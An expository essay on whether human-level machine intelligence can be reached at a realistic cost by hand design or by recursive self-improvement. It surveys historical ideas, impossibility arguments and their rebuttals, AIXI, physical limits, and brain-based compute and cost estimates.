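# Human-Level Machine Intelligence at a Realistic Cost, and Self-Improvement Beyond It

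## The two paths and the terms needed to compare them

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do the intellectual work people do, at least as well as a competent person. Researchers have considered two paths to it since the early days of computing. On the first, people choose the system's architecture (the structure of the program), training method and goals, and improve the design until the machine matches a person at a cost someone would pay. The result is a hand-designed system, even if it has learned its internal settings from data. On the second, a self-improving system changes its own code, settings or training method, or builds its successor. It keeps the changes that work and repeats the process from the better version.

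Self-improvement is the upper bound of what people usually consider when they ask how capable machines might become. Human skill limits the hand-designed path, because engineers can't build a design that none of them can think of. A machine that surpassed every engineer could find the designs people would have found and others, so self-improvement should reach at least as far as hand design and perhaps much further. The far end is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every domain. This is an upper bound, not a forecast. Hand-designed machines can also exceed the human level, as pocket calculators did in arithmetic decades ago.

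### Early statements of both ideas

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made a very early estimate of what the hand-designed path would require. He asked what a computer would need to do well at the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of this storage held visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the game required more than 10^9 digits, about half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Machines of the day could store 10^7. He did not expect speed to be an obstacle, because electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

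The remaining problem was the programming. Turing wrote roughly a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". This estimate of 3,000 programmer-years divides a guess at the program's size by his own daily output, and he immediately looked for a faster method.

His alternative was to program a child's mind and educate it. An experimenter would teach one "child machine", see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can pick a likely fix instead of waiting for a random mutation. He also expected the teacher to know very little about what went on inside the pupil.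 Modern AI resembles the child machine much more than the work of sixty programmers. In both schemes, people stay in charge of the design.

The idea that such a process might feed itself is about as old. Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, and the disturbance dies away. In a few minds one idea sets off a whole theory, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. The mathematician John von Neumann described a similar threshold for machines that build machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he held that an automaton below a certain complexity can make only automata simpler than itself, while one above it can make more complex ones. Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely,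 so the threshold has no numerical value.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the self-improvement path its standard definition. I. J. Good, a British statistician, called a machine ultraintelligent if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concluded that such a machine would design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". In his account the two paths follow one another, with people building the first ultraintelligent machine, most likely with vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines then design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess at. He accepted that computers might be perhaps a million times faster than the brain, but still thought the first ultraintelligent machine would need to carry out very many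 operations in parallel.

Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some quotations of the passage omit. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, but it did not.

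Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, developed the idea from 2001 under the name "seed AI", meaning a starting program, written by people, that grows by improving itself. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, the important feature is that each improvement increases the system's capacity to improve, whereas ordinary optimisation only makes the system better at some task. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Yudkowsky's writings popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have introduced it. In its broad sense, the phrase means a loop in which each gain in an AI system helps to produce the next. Authors disagree about whether the phrase still applies when people take part in the loop.

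### Where today's systems belong

Today's leading AI systems are partly designed by people and partly produced by automated processes. A large language model, the type of program behind current chatbots and coding agents, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. People choose the architecture, the data and the goals of training, and the training procedure then sets the weights automatically. AI models also write much of the code that goes into their successors.

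Some writers object to calling this self-improvement. The essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* contrasts researchers who link specialised tools into automated workflows with the legendary single AI that modifies itself into a superintelligence. Lermen makes a related objection in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*. Yudkowsky's 2008 discussion concerned an AI that rewrites the algorithm it is running on, whereas OpenAI's plan for hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, which the company describes as recursive self-improvement, looks to Lermen like the automation of a research department. Lermen thinks this difference changes some of the consequences.

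Mixed cases can be sorted well enough by counting a system as hand-designed as long as people decide which changes to its design to keep, where the design means the architecture, code, training method or goals. Adjustments to the weights during ordinary training don't count as design changes, because they happen inside a procedure that people fixed beforehand. A laboratory where AI writes every line of code but a research lead chooses which ideas go into the next model is therefore still on the hand-designed path. A program is on the self-improvement path if it rewrites its own code, takes a test and keeps the new version whenever the score goes up, without a person making that decision.

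The convention makes a sharp distinction out of a difference of degree. People may study each change, check one in a hundred, or approve whatever the machine proposes. Even a program that decides which of its own changes to keep usually relies on a test that people designed, and Zhang and colleagues found that the most sophisticated self-modifying systems still depend on outside benchmarks and on criteria that human engineers wrote. The distinction is also unrelated to capability, since a hand-designed system can be far more capable than a self-improving one, and a program that rewrites itself may gain very little by doing so.

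For that last reason it helps to ask how deep the self-improvement goes. Zhang and colleagues use a scale that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015:

- Self-modification alters a program without necessarily making it better. Computer viruses that change their own code to escape detection are an example.
- Weak self-improvement raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Automated search for better network architectures belongs here.
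- Strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind.

Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current self-improving language models and agents at the weak level and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level.

### What "human-level" covers

A machine can reach the human level on a single task, on a whole job or on all the intellectual work that people do, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A single task, such as translating a contract or fixing a bug in a program, is a defined piece of work, and someone can check the result. A job also includes deciding what needs doing, handling unusual cases and answering for mistakes. Turing's imitation game doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, since it tests whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation.

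The notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online seminar on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raise questions about which humans a "human-level" machine should match, how many of them, and whether the comparison should cover only work that somebody would pay for or also activities like daydreaming. If replacing people in their jobs were enough, farm machinery would have met the standard long ago, because almost everyone used to work on farms. The notes also point out that mental skills are diverse and a machine's strengths won't match a person's, so by the time a machine is at least as good as people at every skill, it will be much better than they are at many. This matters for comparing the two paths, because human-level intelligence in the broadest sense would already be superhuman in places, and so closer to superintelligence than the two names suggest.

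### What "a realistic cost" includes

"The cost of AI" can refer to three different costs. Development cost is the one-off expense of the research, experiments, data and training needed to create a system. Turing's 3,000 programmer-years were a development cost. Running cost is what the finished system consumes to do a given piece of work. Checking cost is the expense of having someone check the result, which on difficult work can exceed the running cost.

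The last two combine into the cost per accepted result, which is the running cost plus the checking cost of each attempt, divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose an attempt costs $2 to run and $20 of expert time to check, and half the attempts pass. Each accepted result then costs $44. A person who reliably does the same work for $40 is cheaper, even though the machine's running cost per attempt is a twentieth of the person's fee. Halving the running cost lowers the cost per accepted result only to $42, while raising the success rate to 80 per cent lowers it to $27.50.

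Development cost differs because it is spread over every use. A billion dollars adds $1,000 to the cost of each result if the system produces a million of them, and ten cents if it produces ten billion. A system that is expensive to develop can therefore be economical for common work but far too expensive for rare work.

Much of the money on both paths goes to compute, the computing power a system uses. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s means operations per second. Training compute builds a model and experimental compute tests research ideas, so both belong to development cost. Inference compute runs the finished model and belongs to running cost.

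Better algorithms can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when a new method reaches the same level with half the compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. The measure is narrow, and they note that a fuller one would include performance on practical tasks and account for gains that depend on model size.

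### Help, automation, acceleration, explosion

Discussions of self-improvement often run together four different things.

AI assists AI research when it makes human researchers more productive, and fully automates it when it does the research without them. Cunningham and colleagues define a related condition, automatability, which holds when AI can make technical improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Regulation or slow adoption could keep people employed for years after research becomes automatable. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, is repeated self-improvement that takes machines far beyond human intelligence.

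A hypothetical laboratory with a hundred researchers and a fixed stock of chips shows how each can happen without the next. The laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency in twelve months.

The lab buys a coding assistant, and the next doubling takes ten months. The researchers still choose and interpret every experiment, and the work would stop without them, so AI is helping with the research but has not automated it.

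Some years later, AI does all of the work as well as the hundred researchers did, for the same money, and the researchers leave. By then they have used up the easy ideas, so progress slows even with full automation. Successive doublings take twelve months, then fifteen, then nineteen.

Changing one assumption produces self-sustaining acceleration. If each doubling improves the AI researchers by more than enough to offset the harder problems, the doublings take twelve months, then ten, then eight, on the same chips. After a few rounds, the experiments need more chip time than the laboratory has, so progress slows and the systems settle somewhat above the best human researchers, without an explosion.

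Some authors, including Cunningham and colleagues, use "intelligence explosion" more strictly to mean that capability reaches infinity at a definite date, which is also called a finite-time singularity. Growth can accelerate forever without producing one. If successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months, their total length grows without limit, and efficiency becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months), infinitely many doublings fit within 24 months. No physical machine could do that, so a model with this property must stop applying before the date it gives.

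The four also need not arrive in order. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, the number of human researchers stays constant, and progress accelerates if AI's contribution to research grows strongly enough with each advance. Progress at the imaginary laboratory could therefore be accelerating in this way while all hundred researchers still work there.

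## What theory says about matching and exceeding the human mind

### Why a human-level machine should be possible

The usual argument that machines can match people is that the brain is a physical organ that produces human intelligence, and no known law of physics reserves that ability for living tissue. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this into two arguments with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He counts a machine as intelligent if it behaves intelligently, which sets aside John Searle's objection that a perfect simulation of a brain might understand nothing. Searle may be right, but his objection doesn't affect what work a machine can do or what that work costs.

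The emulation argument starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Another premise is that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce a person's approximate patterns of behaviour. Such an emulation would have human-level intelligence, so human-level AI will arrive unless a war, a ban or a lack of interest stops people from building one. One possible objection is that a non-physical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way no machine could copy.

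The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. But if intelligence arose only through an extraordinary run of accidents, engineers can't count on repeating it. We can't infer from our own existence how likely those accidents were, because any species that asks the question must already have come through them. Engineers do have a working brain to study, which evolution lacked.

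Neither argument includes a limit on cost. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries, and a machine that took a century to build and needed a power station to run would satisfy both conclusions. The arguments make a human-level machine likely at some price, but the hand-designed path requires a stronger conclusion than that.

The best-known attempt to show that no machine could match a mathematician uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof strong enough for arithmetic, one can construct a true sentence that the rules can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the sentence is true while a machine following the rules can't prove it, so minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and looked to quantum processes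 in the brain for what machines lack. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) still draws on the argument in claiming that current neural networks can't reach general intelligence at any scale. The standard reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional as well. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person would have to know that the rules describing their own thinking are consistent. Nobody knows this, and people contradict themselves often enough to make it doubtful. Turing had already pointed out in 1950 that a person may outdo one particular machine, but never all machines at once. Chalmers adds that even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could build devices that use the same quantum processes.

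Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the mind is physical but deny that anyone can build a machine to equal it. Computers run models, they argue, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a person in a changing social world. A simulation from basic physics would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and a description of their surroundings. Learning from data also fails, in their view, because it relies on the future resembling the training data, which nothing guarantees in a complex system. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that what happens along one history need not match the average over all possible histories. In their example, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round.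 But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, a decline of about 5 per cent a round.

The particle count would matter if an emulation had to copy every particle, but Chalmers's argument requires it only to approximate the brain's behaviour. The molecules in a brain constantly jostle at random without making the person less intelligent. The argument about changing worlds would also rule out human intelligence, because people too learn from a single finite past and cope, without a guarantee, with a future that differs from it. Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they warn that good results in training may not carry over to new conditions, but this is a reason to check a machine's work and doesn't prove that the machine can't do it.

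### Whether training can find the right program

Even if a program that behaves like a person is possible, someone has to find it. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this proves only that suitable settings exist, and that training on finite data may never reach them. The expense of the search is part of development cost, and the most ambitious impossibility result in this area concerns that expense.

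In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to learn human-like behaviour from examples under ideal conditions. Each example pairs a situation, encoded as a string of *n* binary digits, with something a person might do in it. A larger *n* allows more complicated situations. Dr Ingenia can draw error-free examples from the true distribution of human behaviour, D, and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

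The task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit K, that does slightly better than guessing. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set that people might show in situation *s*, the program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Suppose 10 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like. Guessing then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia may also fail on some attempts, as long as the chance of success shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/*n*.

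Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia theorem" states that it is intractable, meaning that no method solves every case in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. They prove this by reduction, showing that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard.

That problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, provides strings of *n* digits, each labeled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling and routing problems.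 Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. We would give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, test the program it returns on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If a perfect predictor exists, the method must eventually return a program that beats chance; otherwise, no program it returns can. The best score therefore shows which case holds. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so the fast learning method can't exist.

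Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that the resources needed become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They argue that systems built in the next few decades can only be "decoys", which look human in loose tests but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of single broad abilities, such as language or reasoning, and of any plan to build a mind piece by piece. In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write of machine learning that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

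*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof is flawed because it changes the meaning of D partway through. In the description of the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, the learning method must handle any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be any that a fast program is able to generate. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the photographs they look at contain edges, surfaces and objects. A method might learn all of this structure and still fail on labels from a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input beyond recovery. Such a method could not be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it could exist without contradiction.

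Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with other learning tasks. Any task will do, because the proof uses no facts about people. The same steps would then show that nobody can train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although neural networks did this successfully in 2012. They would even show that no program can learn to separate images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones.

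This reply defeats the theorem as a claim about human-level AI. A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour contains patterns too hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that it could do this by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are impossible to predict from examples. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and a record that includes the written steps is easier to learn from. Leaving the steps out can make learning impossible, as when someone enciphers messages with a secret random key, but predicting those messages was never part of human intelligence. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved the opposite claim, and that a method suited to learning everything people do may never be found.

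Results like Hirahara's describe the hardest cases of a problem, so a given case may still be easy. Guerzhoy compares this to SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly solve any formula whose clauses each contain at most two terms. *10 quick takes about AGI*, an online essay, notes that NP-hardness would limit even a superintelligence that had to solve every case exactly. NP-hardness doesn't rule out approximate answers, shortcuts that exploit a pattern in a particular case, or plans that avoid the problem.

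Intractability also doesn't establish a cost, because it describes how the number of steps grows with the problem size *n*, not how large that number is. At *n* = 500, an intractable method that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only 32, while a tractable one that takes n^10 steps needs about 10^27. Estimating a cost from the Ingenia theorem would require the *n* of ordinary work and the running time of the best method at that size, and the theorem provides neither.

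This kind of result does establish that no learning method works well on all possible data. A method succeeds when its built-in assumptions (its "inductive bias") suit the data. Convolutional networks, the type that first did well on ImageNet, learn from photographs easily because their design treats a shape the same way wherever it appears. We need experiments to find out whether any method has a bias that makes all of human work practical to learn. So van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody can call human-level AI mathematically inevitable.

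Even a sound version of the theorem would concern how hard it is to develop a program that does what a mind does, not how hard it is to run one. Cognitive scientists generally assume that minds do only what limited brains can do in a realistic time, which *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the tractable cognition thesis. If that is true, such a program need not be slow. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for this, since their theorem holds even if every candidate program runs quickly. Evolution produced the human brain without learning from records of human behaviour, so it solved a different problem from Dr Ingenia's.

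### How much room there is above the human level

Machine intelligence would stop at the human level only for a special reason. Chalmers considers two such reasons and finds neither very plausible. One is that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, and the other is that they can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Most ways of building an intelligent machine are also easy to extend. For example, engineers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation is the exception, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent. Emulation would need some other method to go beyond the human level.

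Theory also describes an upper end of the scale. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised an ideal agent called AIXI, which takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible in a world it does not know. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A world that needs a 20-bit program starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 10 bits. After each observation, the worlds that predicted it gain weight and the others lose it, by the ordinary rules of probability. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the weighted mixture. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because an unfamiliar action scores well whenever the information it brings is expected to add more reward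 later than the action gives up.

AIXI leads to a definition of intelligence, which Hutter published with Shane Legg. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is the sum, over all computable worlds μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where V is the agent's expected reward in that world. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, though a specialised program can still beat it on a narrow set of tasks. The worlds in the sum include ones that keep changing, and the theory doesn't require them to be ergodic, so Landgrebe and Smith's condition is no obstacle to an ideal learner.

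No computer can run AIXI, because its sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given world. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it to keep improving steadily.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, treats AIXI, which it calls "Universal AI", as the endpoint of machine intelligence. Its scale runs from AGI, a system about as capable as the median person on most intellectual tasks, through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to AIXI. To count as ASI, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. This is a much higher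 bar than the usual definition of superintelligence, which only compares the machine with the best individual people.

AIXI sits at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, well above humans, but we can't tell from it how far along the scale a physical machine can get. Nobody can compute a person's score, so the distance between people and AIXI hasn't been measured. Genewein and colleagues also find in the theory some reason to think that present methods could reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier. Training a huge network to predict varied data resembles the part of AIXI that predicts, and planning can be added on top. They describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

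Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejected the idea of a scale of intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He described intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, which animals, people and machines combine in different proportions, and argued that "smarter than humans" therefore has no clear meaning. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects treating intelligence as a single linear quantity. On that view, very capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. These failures don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, and high IQ test scores don't show broad ability.

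A theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes part of Kelly's point precise. If a finite list of tasks can be weighted in any way, the lowest average score an agent can get is its score on its worst task. A system that scores 99 per cent on 999 tasks and zero on the thousandth could average zero, because all the weight could be on the thousandth. Anyone who calls a system generally intelligent therefore has to say which tasks count and by how much. The Legg–Hutter score makes one such choice by favouring simple worlds. But simplicity depends to some extent on the programming language used to measure it, and simple worlds need not be the ones people care about.

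But comparing machines with people doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. A machine that beats people at every task on a list is ahead however the tasks are weighted, and Genewein and colleagues define ASI roughly this way, by performance on virtually all tasks. Chalmers also restates the argument for self-improvement without a single scale. It requires some ability, such as programming, that machines can use to build successors with more of that ability, and other abilities must rise with it. Each of those abilities may be linked to it more or less closely, and he finds a link to scientific skill more plausible than a link to happiness. The psychologist Steven Pinker still denies that superintelligence is a coherent concept. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who debated him, can't define it exactly but can think of feats that would convince him a machine had it. Questions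 of cost hardly depend on this disagreement, because a buyer can compare a machine with a person one job at a time.

### What speed, copying and memory add, and what physics allows

A program only as intelligent as a person would still have advantages that no person has. Its owner could move it to faster hardware, or give it more chips if the work can be split into parts. Today's language models can already process several books in seconds. Chalmers doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, and speed may not help a program that lacks the right ideas. But it would still be valuable to a customer, who could get ten years of competent work in one year.

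Copying may matter more for cost. Training a surgeon or an engineer takes decades, and each new one has to start from the beginning. Once a program has learned a job, its owner can start a thousand copies with all its experience, then stop them when demand falls. Copies that are identical neural networks can also pool what they learn, because the training procedure can average the adjustments from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies doesn't make any single copy more intelligent, though a large and well-organised group might manage work that no member could do alone.

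Memory is already the most visible advantage machines have. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, whereas a program's working memory grows with its hardware, and current models have memorised large parts of the internet. The brain may have advantages too, such as analogue signals that use less energy than digital ones. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that people had to form compact abstractions about the world and one another because they communicate so slowly, and that machines with much faster connections may never need to. Training on human writing seems to pass on many of those abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether it passes on enough.

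Physics limits all of this at levels far above present machines:

- Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so distant parts of a large computer can't respond to one another instantly.
- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. One watt therefore pays for at most about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures a second. Reversible designs, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less.
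- Bremermann's limit allows one kilogram of matter to process roughly 10^50 bits a second.
- The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region with a given energy can hold. For one kilogram in a sphere 10 centimetres in radius, the cap is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits on processing. The price of chips and electricity will stop most projects long before they reach those limits. Genewein and colleagues add that one can rarely tell from the limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

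The time needed for experiments and observation is a tighter constraint. Kelly calls the belief that enough thought can solve any problem "thinkism," and objects that much knowledge comes only from experiments that faster thinking cannot speed up. Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for cells to grow. If machines think a thousand times faster, the nine years shrink to just over three days, but the project still takes about a year, roughly a tenfold speedup. Genewein and colleagues agree that this limit applies to organisms, economies and the weather, wherever simulations are not precise enough to replace observation.

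A more capable researcher can spend less time waiting for experiments by needing fewer of them, choosing more informative ones, running them in parallel or finding the answer in existing data. How much this helps depends on the field. Pure mathematics involves almost no waiting, and AI systems have already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checked proofs. A trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take five years, so the same machine could be far ahead of people in mathematics but only modestly faster in medicine.

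François Chollet, a French AI researcher, raised a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain works together with a body, an environment and a culture, and is good at the problems they present. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In his view, most of what people can do comes from the books, tools and institutions of their civilisation, so a better brain alone would add little. He also cited the mathematical result that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

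That last argument fails for the same reason as the Ingenia theorem. The problems people care about are a small, highly structured part of all possible problems, and a system can be excellent at those without being any good at the rest. Chollet's claim about civilisation is stronger, but today's AI systems don't work in isolation either. They train on civilisation's writing, use its software, and can work in large groups. Genewein and colleagues partly build his point into their definition of ASI by comparing it with organisations of experts rather than a lone genius. His argument still counts against estimates based only on the machine. An AI chemist without a laboratory can suggest a reaction but can't find out whether it works, so the cost of a result has to include the laboratory.

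## Cost estimates drawn from the brain and from evolution

In theory, a human-level machine is possible at some price, and the brain offers a way to guess that price because it is the only working example of human intelligence. The basic method is to estimate how much computation a brain performs, find what a computer of that power costs, and project falling prices forward to the date when someone would pay for one. Later versions also include an estimate of the computation needed to train the machine, which is far larger.

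### Counting the brain's operations

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. A retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions a second. The brain has roughly 100,000 times the retina's volume, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions a second.

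Moravec's estimate depends on his choice to scale by volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a later account of his forecasts, he recalled getting 10^13 in the 1980s, when he scaled by the number of neurons instead. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, could stand for the rest of the brain. He estimated that columns of cells in the cortex exchange roughly 10^16 signals a second.

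Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted signals directly. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons), 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and got about 10^17 operations a second. He treated this as close to an upper bound, because many neurons seem to fire together only to make a signal distinguishable from noise, and took Moravec's 10^14 as the lower bound. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

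The most thorough estimate is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's shorter account of the work, sets out four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the signals between neurons. Carlsmith thinks each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, at least a hundred times less often than Bostrom assumed. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thinks simple models of learning fit within the same range.
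- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that software can imitate, as Moravec did. An image classifier running at human speed uses about 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle guesses are that it does a hundredth of the work needed to match people, and that people use 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain for the task, which implies 10^15 to 10^16 for the whole brain. Detailed neural-network models of the retina lead instead to 10^16 to 10^20.
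- The limit method starts from Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. On the brain's 20 watts, an ideal computer of the ordinary kind could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.
- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. One such comparison suggests 10^14 or less, another 10^16 to 3 × 10^17.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

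The range stays wide because neuroscientists can't reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a living, behaving animal, and don't know which details affect thought. If a faithful model of one neuron needs its own deep network, the total rises to perhaps 10^21. If groups of neurons mostly repeat one another, a program could replace each group with something much simpler, and the total might fall below 10^13. These figures all estimate how much computation would be enough, and a cleverer design might need less. Carlsmith warns that the experts he found may have leaned towards low estimates.

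### The price of a brain-hour

Moravec thought a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only once its "brain" cost about $1,000. Until then, he saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer for one artificial person when millions of real people were available for less. The cost of renting a computer can be compared with wages more directly than its purchase price can.

Suppose a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100, rents for $3 an hour and averages 40 per cent of its peak because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s for an hour then requires 2.5 chips and costs $7.50. At the same rate, 10^13 FLOP/s costs 7.5 cents an hour and 10^17 FLOP/s costs $750.

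Compared with a skilled worker who costs $60 an hour, the machine costs 1/800 as much at the low estimate, an eighth as much at the middle estimate, and more than twelve times as much at the high estimate. The two cost the same at 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Doubling the machine's rent would halve that figure, but this is a small change given that the brain estimates span a factor of ten thousand. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the cost of raw arithmetic is no longer an obstacle. This calculation leaves out memory, which may be the tighter limit when a computer imitates a brain, and assumes that the program exists and does the work as well as the person.

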